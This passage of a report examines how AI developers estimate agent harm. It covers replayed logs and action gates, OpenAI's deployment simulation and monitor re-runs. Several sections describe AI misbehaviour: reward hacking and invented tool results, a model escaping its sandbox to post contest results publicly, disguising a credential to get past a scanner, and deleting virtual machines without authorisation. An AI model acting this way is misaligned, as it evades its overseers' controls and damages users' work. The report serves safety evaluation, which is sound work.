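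Some agents keep retrying blocked actions. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. The figure fell to 1.4 when the gate explained what was missing. Because the wording of a refusal can change how often an agent retries, a company that rewrites it needs new runs. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that retried blocked calls until they had used up their budget. In one flight-booking episode, a guard blocked all 50 calls, including harmless lookups.

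In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) reached the same conclusion mathematically: if blocking an action changes what an agent proposes next, logs recorded without the gate may not determine how safe the agent would be with it.

The old log still gives a range for the harm the changed agent could do. At the low end, the agent gives up after every refusal and does no further harm. At the high end, it causes harm whenever it has a step left after a refusal. The range tends to widen in longer episodes because the gate has more chances to block an action. If a gate had a 2% chance of a first block at each step, about 45% of 40-step episodes (0.98⁴⁰) would have no block.

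In *agent-risk*, a retry gate left 77% of episodes unchanged after one step and 57% after 40 steps. Based on the log, the harm rate at 40 steps could be anywhere from 0.043 to 0.473. For a gate that stopped the agent, the range from the same log was 0.043 to 0.067, and all of that uncertainty came from episodes with unknown outcomes.

The company needs targeted re-runs to narrow the range for a retry gate. For each episode in which the gate would have blocked a step, the company restores a snapshot taken just before that step, gives the agent the refusal and lets it continue live with the gate in place. It uses the log for all other episodes.

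### What the method assumes

The method assumes that nothing else changes. The model, tools, users and server software must behave as they did when the company recorded the log. A company that installs a gate and updates the model in the same release can't use the old log to predict the result. It also can't rely on episodes from spring if customers ask for different things in autumn.

It also assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the change, so nothing the agent reads before the first block may reveal that the gate exists. An agent that keeps notes between episodes could break this assumption even if nobody tells it about the gate, by noting in one episode that the gate refused a call and reading that note in the next.

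A company that uses a gate to stop the agent must state how much harm it assumes a stop causes. The prediction of 0.039 assumes that stops cause none. But the gate could, for instance, stop an agent halfway through server maintenance and leave the server offline. In the log of 1,000 episodes, the gate would have stopped 372 before any harm had occurred. If one in six of those stops later caused harm, the rate would be 0.039 + 0.372 × 1/6, or about 0.10. The researchers can't check this against the log, since no episode in it ended with such a stop, and they did not test it live.

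Targeted re-runs also need snapshots that restore the live situation closely enough for restored agents to cause harm as often as live ones would. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish repeating the live agent's steps exactly from continuing with the same probabilities, and an estimate of the harm rate needs only the latter.

Restoring the files alone may not be enough for that, because a sandbox's state also includes the memory of its running programs (*DeltaBox*, 2026). If a tester restores the files but not a debugging session that was open at the time, the agent continues with part of its work missing. *AGENT-RISK* compared only the files. That was probably adequate in one of its tests, where it confirmed that no snapshot depended on other running programs. In an earlier procedure, all ten attempts to restore an episode partway through failed the check, so the paper left those episodes as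 a range.

*ReplayRCA* uses a stricter check. Its software first repeats every recorded action, and changes nothing unless every result matches the original byte for byte. This works only in an environment with no randomness.

A clean sandbox cannot replace a snapshot as the starting point for a test. In one test, a second agent took over a workspace from a first and broke a rule in 11.5% of 1,600 episodes. The rate was 17.8% when the second agent did the same tasks in a clean sandbox, and about 11.8% when it started from a snapshot of the first agent's work. The clean start overstated the harm here, but it could just as well understate it on other tasks.

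Most companies have no snapshots of past episodes, but they may not need any if the agent worked only on a database. For the airline agent, AGENT-RISK rebuilt each database by repeating the logged changes. With a retry gate, the harm rate was 0.4975 on the rebuilt databases, compared with 0.4983 live.

For coding agents, *Trace2Eval* (2026) reconstructs the user's original files from an ordinary log. An AI agent repeats the recorded tool calls and adjusts its guess about the starting files until the results resemble the recorded ones. A model also judges how close the match is. The reconstructed environment is an estimate, so a company should check it against live runs before using it to approve a gate.

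### Two retry gates and 7,200 episodes

The main test had Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, carry out ordinary command-line tasks in a sandbox. An episode counted as harmful if the agent executed an action that broke the sandbox's rules, such as using the network or changing files outside its working folders.

The researchers first logged 7,200 episodes without a gate and saved snapshots before risky steps. They then considered two gates, each allowing two retries. Gate 1 would have stepped in during 14% of the episodes, and the stricter gate 2 during 41%. Their approval rule, which they had set in advance, required 95% confidence that the harm rate was at most 0.25 and the share of successful tasks at least 0.37.

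| Harm rate | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| With targeted re-runs | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Decision | reject | approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate, because both ranges include 0.25. With the re-runs, the rule rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2. Live runs of both gates on the same 7,200 tasks led to the same decisions. The researchers had finalized their estimates before looking at the live results.

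The calculation for gate 2 follows the three-case formula:

| Case | Episodes | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 4,271 | 387 |
| Stop (blocked at the last step, with no chance to retry) | 92 | 23 |
| Continue | 2,837 | 730 |
| Total | 7,200 | 1,140 |

Dividing 1,140 by 7,200 gives 0.158. The range from the log alone implies that about 311 of the 2,837 continuing episodes were already harmful before the refusal. In the other 2,526 or so, the outcome depended on what the agent did next. If none of these turned harmful, the rate would be 0.100, and if all of them did, it would be 0.451. In the re-runs, about 420 of these, or 17%, turned harmful.

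The approval of gate 2 is also fairly safe from errors in the snapshots. Leaving sampling error aside, live agents would have had to cause harm after a refusal in about 43% of those episodes, instead of 17%, to push the gate over the limit of 0.25. For a gate with an estimate just under the limit, even a small restoration error could reverse the decision. The researchers prove that no number of re-runs can settle the decision when the possible error is as large as the remaining gap to the limit.

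Both estimates were slightly too low. The differences of 0.008 and 0.007 were within the accepted margin of 0.015, but they were probably not due to chance, since the 90% intervals excluded zero. The researchers made four such comparisons, including ones for the airline agent and a smaller command-line agent. Live harm was higher than the estimate in all four, by 0.001 to 0.008, so a company that uses this method should leave some room between the estimate and its limit.

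Simpler ways of reading the same log did worse. One assumes that an agent stops after any refusal, so it misses both the harm agents do afterwards and the tasks they still complete. It gives harm rates of 0.2445 for gate 1 and 0.1002 for gate 2. Gate 1 would have wrongly passed, and gate 2 would have wrongly failed because its estimated success rate was only 0.334.

Another method is to delete the blocked steps from the log and keep everything that followed. This gave harm estimates of 0.311 and 0.190, which were too high by 0.023 and 0.025 but still led to the right decisions. The researchers tried this method only after seeing the live results, so it provides weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

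All of these results come from two sandboxed settings, the command line and the airline, and from one family of open-weight models. None of the agents was trying to evade oversight. An agent trying to do so might react quite differently to a refusal, and could also behave differently when restored from a snapshot.

Harm was also common in these tests. Without a gate, the agent in the main test broke a rule in about 34% of its episodes. A deployed agent presumably fails far less often, so a company would need many more episodes to measure a gate's effect.

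### What the re-runs cost

The targeted re-runs used 31,706 calls to the agent's model, 15% of the 204,875 used to run both gates live on all 7,200 tasks. The company wouldn't need such a large live test to reach a decision, so the actual saving in calls would be smaller.

The researchers therefore worked out how small the live test could have been. For each size, they drew 500 random subsets of the live episodes and checked how often a subset led to the right decision on both gates. The smallest size that did so in at least 90% of the draws was 2,232 episodes per gate. The re-runs used about half as many calls as a live test of that size would have.

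This comparison is post hoc, because the researchers could find the right size for the live test only once they had its results. A company without those results might choose a test that was too small to support a decision or larger than necessary. When live tests cost the same as the re-runs, only 56% of the draws led to the right decision on both gates.

The saving also depends on already having the log, which took another 102,779 calls to produce. If the company had to produce the log just for this purpose, the live test would cost less than half as much as the log and re-runs together. This matters less for a deployed agent, because its everyday work produces the log anyway.

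Snapshots take extra storage and time, and the company has to save them before it knows which gate it will want. In the main test, the harness saved 16,456 snapshots, which took up 441 gigabytes in total. Each took an average of 3.1 seconds to save. The researchers later calculated that 6,332 snapshots, taking up 173 gigabytes, would have been enough to estimate harm.

The smaller number comes from saving a snapshot only before a step whose risk score is higher than every earlier score in the episode. In the four-step episode, steps 0 to 3 have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the company might set the threshold anywhere from 0.15 upwards. A gate with a threshold of 0.15 would first block step 1, and one with a threshold of 0.94 would first block step 2. No gate would first block step 3, because any gate that blocks a score of 0.30 would already have blocked 0.97. The company therefore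 needs snapshots only before steps 1 and 2.

### An announced gate

To test what happens when the agent knows about the gate, the researchers ran 400 tasks under three conditions: no gate, an unannounced gate that stopped the agent, and the same gate announced in the agent's instructions.

The gate stopped 153 episodes when it was unannounced and 181 when the agent was warned about it, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.0). Replay of the old log predicted the unannounced gate's results reasonably well but underestimated how often the announced gate would stop the agent.

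Each of the three conditions had 10 harmful episodes. The announcement made the agent less useful but didn't make it measurably safer or more dangerous, though 10 cases are too few to detect a moderate change. The unannounced gate ended 38% of the episodes but didn't measurably reduce harm either.

It isn't clear that the agent was reacting to the meaning of the announcement, because any extra text in the instructions might change its behaviour somewhat. A fourth condition, with an unrelated sentence of the same length, would help separate the two explanations.

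A company that tells its agent about a new gate should include that announcement when it tests the agent. Evaluation awareness raises a similar problem, because an agent that recognises a test may not behave as it would in use. This problem arises with OpenAI's deployment simulation.

### A new model

Old logs can settle very little about an agent after the company replaces its model. The researchers reran 99 logged episodes with the same inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced all 99, but the new model reproduced none. With 95% confidence, the new model would reproduce at most 3.7% of such episodes.

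Much smaller changes had nearly the same effect. The original model reproduced 2 of the 99 episodes when the researchers switched the server's arithmetic routines, and 1 when they changed the numerical precision. A company that moves its agent to different servers may therefore be unable to replay old episodes exactly, even if the agent behaves much as before.

Two models can delete the same file and describe it in different words, so the zero does not mean that the new model is more dangerous, or even that it does different things. A looser rule that compared only the tool calls would match more steps. But a difference in wording at step 0 can still lead to a different action at step 5.

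In other fields, statisticians often deal with this problem by giving more weight to the old records that the new system would have been likely to produce. *The Replay Gap* (2026) explains that this reweighting fails for language models because a model can write an unlimited variety of texts, and the old model would almost never have written most of what the new one writes. The log therefore has hardly any relevant records to reweight.

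Another option is to learn a simulator from the old episodes and use it to generate episodes for the new model, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes, which avoids running the new model in the real environment. But the estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy, and the simulator has the least data about situations that the old model never reached. The new model may be most likely to cause an unfamiliar kind of harm in those situations, so a company that wants to know the new model's harm rate still needs to run it from step 0.

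## Running past traffic through a new model: OpenAI's deployment simulation

An old model's episodes can supply realistic starting points for testing a new model, even though they don't show the new model's harm rate. In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI takes real conversations with the current model, removes the last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. If the new model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 such answers, OpenAI forecasts that it will misbehave about that often after release.

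In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They all work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the main study because it uses private conversations.

### The five steps

Developers often test a new model on prompts that someone wrote or picked because they tend to cause failures. Such tests can reveal severe failures, but not how often ordinary users would meet them. Deployment simulation starts from a random sample of ordinary use instead:

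1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and drops the rest. The part it keeps is called the prefix.
2. The new model answers the last message in each prefix, in a set-up meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
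4. OpenAI fixes the instructions for its graders, models that each look for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast for real use.
5. After the release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the rates with its forecasts.

This is a form of resampling, but one answer includes everything the model does before it returns control to the user. In the *drafts* folder example, the prefix would end with the request to delete the files, and the new agent would have to produce all four steps itself.

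Williams and colleagues usually measure a forecast's error by comparing the forecast rate with the real rate and dividing the larger by the smaller. If they forecast 20 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate is 30, the error is 1.5×. The error is also 1.5× if they forecast 30 and the real rate is 20.

The fifth step is the most valuable because it tests the forecast against real use. But the same grader produces both the predicted and observed rates. If it misses half of all false claims in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half of what they should be.

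### What OpenAI forecast, and against what

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, its coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results provide little evidence about agents that edit files or databases.

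The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concerned deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call. For those nine, the graders also read the model's chain of thought.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before it first looked at the real rates. The main analysis uses the April forecasts.

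The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumes the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

### Right about direction, no better on average

The simulation's most favourable result was for large changes, where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. It predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The cases come from three releases and cover only disallowed content, because OpenAI has no difficult prompts for the other kinds.

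Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. None of the models had given an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. When small changes also count, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation can therefore detect changes in rare misbehaviour that a small set of difficult prompts misses, but its advantage elsewhere is modest.

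The forecast rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5× across the releases. Some of the rates for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
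| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished the task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best success. False reports about tools tripled, and the simulation would have warned OpenAI of it.

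Across all 20 kinds, however, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing had changed. It was closer for 11, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three (p = 0.66). Based on the published rates, the median error for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5× for both methods.

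The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real answers and K is the number the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The score gets much worse when a forecast says "almost never" and the behavior then happens fairly often, so calculator hacking had a large effect. Without it, the simulation and the old rates would have scored almost the same.

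Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×. It beat the old rate in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Dividing the results this way favours the simulation in the first group, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in every category there. Before a release, a developer doesn't know which group a category will fall into.

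The evidence that the simulation beats difficult prompts is also weaker than it first appears. Williams and colleagues publish three versions of the comparison. The simulation's advantage could easily have been chance with the forecasts from before the release (p = 0.13), but it was clear with the April forecasts (p = 0.006). The researchers then corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the forecasts from difficult prompts, which weakened the result (p = 0.047). They don't treat this final version as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. Publishing all three versions was good practice, especially as the correction made their own method look worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate (12 of 13) but not the failure to beat the old rates.

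### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for a model using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, where a model learns to earn reward in training in a way its developers didn't intend. The misbehaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

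The simulation could have caught calculator hacking. When the researchers ran GPT-5.1 on conversations from GPT-5 and audited the new answers, they found this behavior. GPT-5 had not done this in those conversations, so reading the old log would not have revealed it.

This is a single success, though, and an easy one. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. The researchers also already knew about the problem when they ran the audit, and they call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

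The forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the old rate. A developer who had tried to train the behaviour away and relied on this forecast would have concluded that the fix worked.

### Errors of the replay and changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from ChatGPT, or because users bring different requests after the release. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, those of GPT-5.2 and its own. Invented rates for one misbehaviour show how the comparison works:

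| GPT-5.4's answers | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast) | 20 |
| Simulated on its own conversations | 10 |
| Real use | 30 |

The last two rows use the same traffic, so the gap between 10 and 30 comes from the replay environment, an error of 3×. The first two rows use the same environment, so the gap between 20 and 10 comes from the change in traffic, an error of 2×. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast off by only 1.5×, so a forecast can be close even when the simulation is poor.

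In the real data, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect this happened because the software used to run the model differed from ChatGPT's, and they say OpenAI has since fixed this. That is plausible, but they don't report repeating the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the corrected software.

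A developer can make part of this check before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with what the model actually did. This serves the same purpose as re-running an unchanged agent before testing a fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with that model, describes such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Several errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

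The choice of traffic also matters. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes in user traffic may not fully explain this, because OpenAI also altered ChatGPT's instructions during those periods. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

### How rare a failure the study could detect

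The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above 2.86 per 100,000 answers (about 1 in 35,000), and an audit of its real conversations found none.

They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. At the threshold rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%.

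The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on a strong assumption about the audit. If the audit missed a subtle kind of deception every time, a larger sample would not help. OpenAI says its experiments could forecast known misbehaviour only down to rates of about 1 in 200,000 messages. This report later calculates how many runs are needed for rarer failures.

A random sample also contains only the situations that users already bring to the model. The attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity tests, which ordinary ChatGPT conversations would rarely include. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and then adjusting the estimate to account for it. This would help with rare requests, but not with a new tool that earlier users couldn't have tried.

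### Whether the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness should be less of a problem in the simulation than in conventional tests, because real conversations give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also used one monitor to search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested for alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), and another to search for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the model.

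| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classes the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests included contrived scenarios about deception, a mathematics exam and coding tasks. Most were easy to recognise by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called *solution.py*. When the separate copy misclassified real use as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

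The rates were even slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* offers a possible reason. Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, seem to make models suspect a test. If the simulation has fewer of these surprises, models could suspect a test less often there even though it is less realistic.

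These numbers come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier answers come from an older model, and the new model might notice that they aren't its own. The study did not measure this. The two monitors also can't detect suspicion unless the model writes it down.

That second problem has become more serious. OpenAI reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Transformer reported that Astra nevertheless mentions much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it is being tested, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research doubted the value of its own tests as a result. Simulation from real conversations may help with this test awareness, but it does not make the chain of thought easier to monitor, and the graders rely on the chain of thought for nine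 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent's next move depends on what its tools return. OpenAI couldn't run an unreleased agent on live systems to get those results, because the agent might do the damage the test was meant to predict. It therefore had a second model, the tool simulator, write the results the tools would have returned.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 episodes in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They let GPT-5.5 continue from the staff's last request, with GPT-5.4 as the tool simulator. The simulator had four aids:

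- the original episode, so that a repeated call could get the recorded result, including any temporary failure of a service
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a closed environment where the simulator could run commands that needed no network
- a database of calls and results from other episodes
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed another GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same episode and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

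OpenAI's system cards give slightly less favourable figures. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published about two months before the study, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 47.5% of the time. In the GPT-5.6 tests, published in July, the figure was 42%, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The newer judge may have been better at spotting simulated results, or the newer agent may have taken paths that were harder to simulate.

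A convincing transcript does not prove that the simulation reproduces harmful consequences. Suppose the new agent deletes contracts/lease.txt on a drive that exists only in the simulator's text. The simulator might return "done" when the real drive would have denied permission, or the reverse. Either response looks normal to the judge, and there is no real drive to check. The copy of the code allows real checks, but only of changes to files inside it.

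One of OpenAI's own cases shows a limit of simulation. According to a summary by OpenAI's monitor, a staff member had allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software on a larger server. The agent couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running there and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might have been lost. A simulator could write a believable result for each of those commands, but it would have no way to determine what was on the machines or whether anyone had a backup.

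We can also learn almost nothing about harmful runs from the 49.5% average, because they are so rare. In the GPT-5.5 tests, 0.01% of runs involved serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, 120,000 runs would include about 12, and the simulator could get all of them wrong without visibly changing the average.

Comparing how often the agent misbehaves in simulation and in real use gives better evidence. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex episodes, the rates for most kinds of misbehaviour were close to those in real use, roughly within the margin of error. In the GPT-5.6 tests, simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. These comparisons support forecasts of what an agent will try to do, but the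 damage still depends on the real system.

### Testing a fix

A developer who has retrained a model to stop a known misbehaviour could run the old and new versions on the same recent prefixes and compare how often the graders flag each. Both versions receive the same requests, so a flaw in the simulation that affects them equally does not affect the comparison. OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way, comparing a simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulated GPT-5.5.

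Random traffic can also reveal side effects that can't be found by replaying one failed episode. OpenAI's comparison suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would falsely claim to have finished a task about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often (0.07% of answers instead of 0.05%). Some of these differences may be due to chance. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each kind of misbehaviour, so with 20 kinds it should expect up to two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

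The simulated GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, this result is encouraging but doesn't prove the problem is fixed. Only the rate in real use can show that. OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, with real use because it had changed its simulation software too much since making them. It promised to prioritize such checks, but it would be simpler to keep the old software running until the check is complete.

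The method is better suited to testing changes to the model than changes to the systems around it. In the ChatGPT forecasts, the graders assess what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards act, so switching those safeguards off would not change the forecasts. To test a gate this way, a developer would have to build it into the simulation and let the agent react to each refusal. When a failure is rare but already known, re-running the recorded cases takes far fewer runs than waiting for it to appear in a random sample.

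### What a single response leaves out

Each simulation stops after one answer, so if the new model gives bad advice, no user follows it or objects. Because the earlier turns come from recorded conversations, a mistake the new model would have made in its first answer can't affect its fifth.

This matters most for harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on the model, one of the 20 kinds that OpenAI tracks. The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 32.1 per 100,000 answers, three times the forecast of 10.6. The study doesn't show whether the single-answer design caused that error. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but that also requires simulating the user, and a simulated user may not behave like a real one.

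A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one answer, so the design misses less of what it does. It would still miss an agent that writes a misleading note in one session and relies on it in the next. OpenAI reduced the problem in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 tests by taking some prefixes from staff who were already using an early version of the new model.

### What outsiders can do with WildChat

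WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Anyone can have a current model write a new last answer for each conversation and grade the results. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations for each of three models.

The forecasts from WildChat were worse than those from OpenAI's private data, with an average error of 2.44× instead of 1.75×. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5× to 3.1×, though the difference could be due to chance.

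*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation with five OpenAI models, using public conversations from WildChat. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's answers about as often as in real use, although the conversations were years older than the behaviour. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, which include false claims about tools and finished work. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Chat collections of this kind cannot replace long episodes with tools.

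Outsiders can still use WildChat to compare models from different companies, which don't share their private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag answers it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings were almost identical. Petri uses invented scenarios aimed at much more serious misbehaviour, so the agreement may only mean that both rankings reflect the models' general quality. Another weakness is that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was grading OpenAI's own models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

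An outside group can run such a comparison on any model available through a public interface, which normally means after release. It would need early access from the developer to forecast an unreleased model's behaviour, and the developer's figures from real use to check that forecast.

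## Re-running past failures before redeployment: OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods and allowed limited use of it inside the company. During that use, the model took actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and the system around it, re-ran some of the situations in which it had misbehaved, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the case.

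Replit and Railway announced repairs without reporting a re-test. OpenAI reported a re-test but published too little for an outsider to judge how well its repair worked.

### What went wrong and what OpenAI changed

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to report results only in the company's chat, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

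OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the submission reached GitHub, though they have only OpenAI's account of how the model got out.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

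OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough for a long-running model, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It built new tests from the observed failures. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long episodes, and trained this one to remember them better. A new monitor reads the whole episode as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

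OpenAI says that improvements on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. This would be important evidence, because a developer can improve a test score without improving anything else. But OpenAI gave no figures for either the tests or real use.

### What the replay found

To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI re-ran "a small set" of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. These were live re-runs in reconstructed environments, in this report's terms. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity.

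It described three of the misses. In one, the model started a second coding agent with the usual approvals switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. In another, the model found that a resource had disappeared and logged in to the same user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to get into other employees' machines but failed. In the third, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

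Only the timeout kept the third action from doing damage. A state check would find every program still running, while the log would show an attempt to stop them all. If OpenAI rated severity by outcome, this was a minor event. For testing a monitor, it is better to rate the attempt, because the same command could work next time.

OpenAI left out most of what a reader would need to assess the replay:

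- how many environments it re-ran, and how many times
- how many misaligned actions occurred, and what share of them the old and new safeguards caught
- how often the monitor interrupted harmless work
- who or what searched for missed actions and judged their severity
- whether the re-runs used the original model or the retrained one

"Considerably more" is hard to interpret without the total number of misaligned actions. Suppose the old safeguards caught 4 of 10 misaligned actions and the new ones caught 8 of 20. The new safeguards would have caught twice as many but still missed 60%. OpenAI probably meant that the share caught had risen, but it did not publish that share.

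Missed actions also have to be found before they can be counted. If a second model did the searching and had the same blind spots as the monitor, some misses would have gone uncounted, and the monitor would look better than it was.

### Catching an action and no longer attempting it

OpenAI's repair could have worked because the monitor caught more of the model's misaligned actions or because the retrained model attempted fewer of them. A re-run that supports one explanation may not test the other.

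A re-run can show whether the monitor catches misbehaviour only if the model misbehaves again. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this wasn't guaranteed, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. If the model behaves well throughout a re-run, the run can still reveal false alarms, but it should not count as a success for the monitor.

A test of the model's tendency to attempt such actions needs a comparison with the unchanged model. The monitor could catch every attempt in 20 re-runs even if the retrained model misbehaved as often as before.

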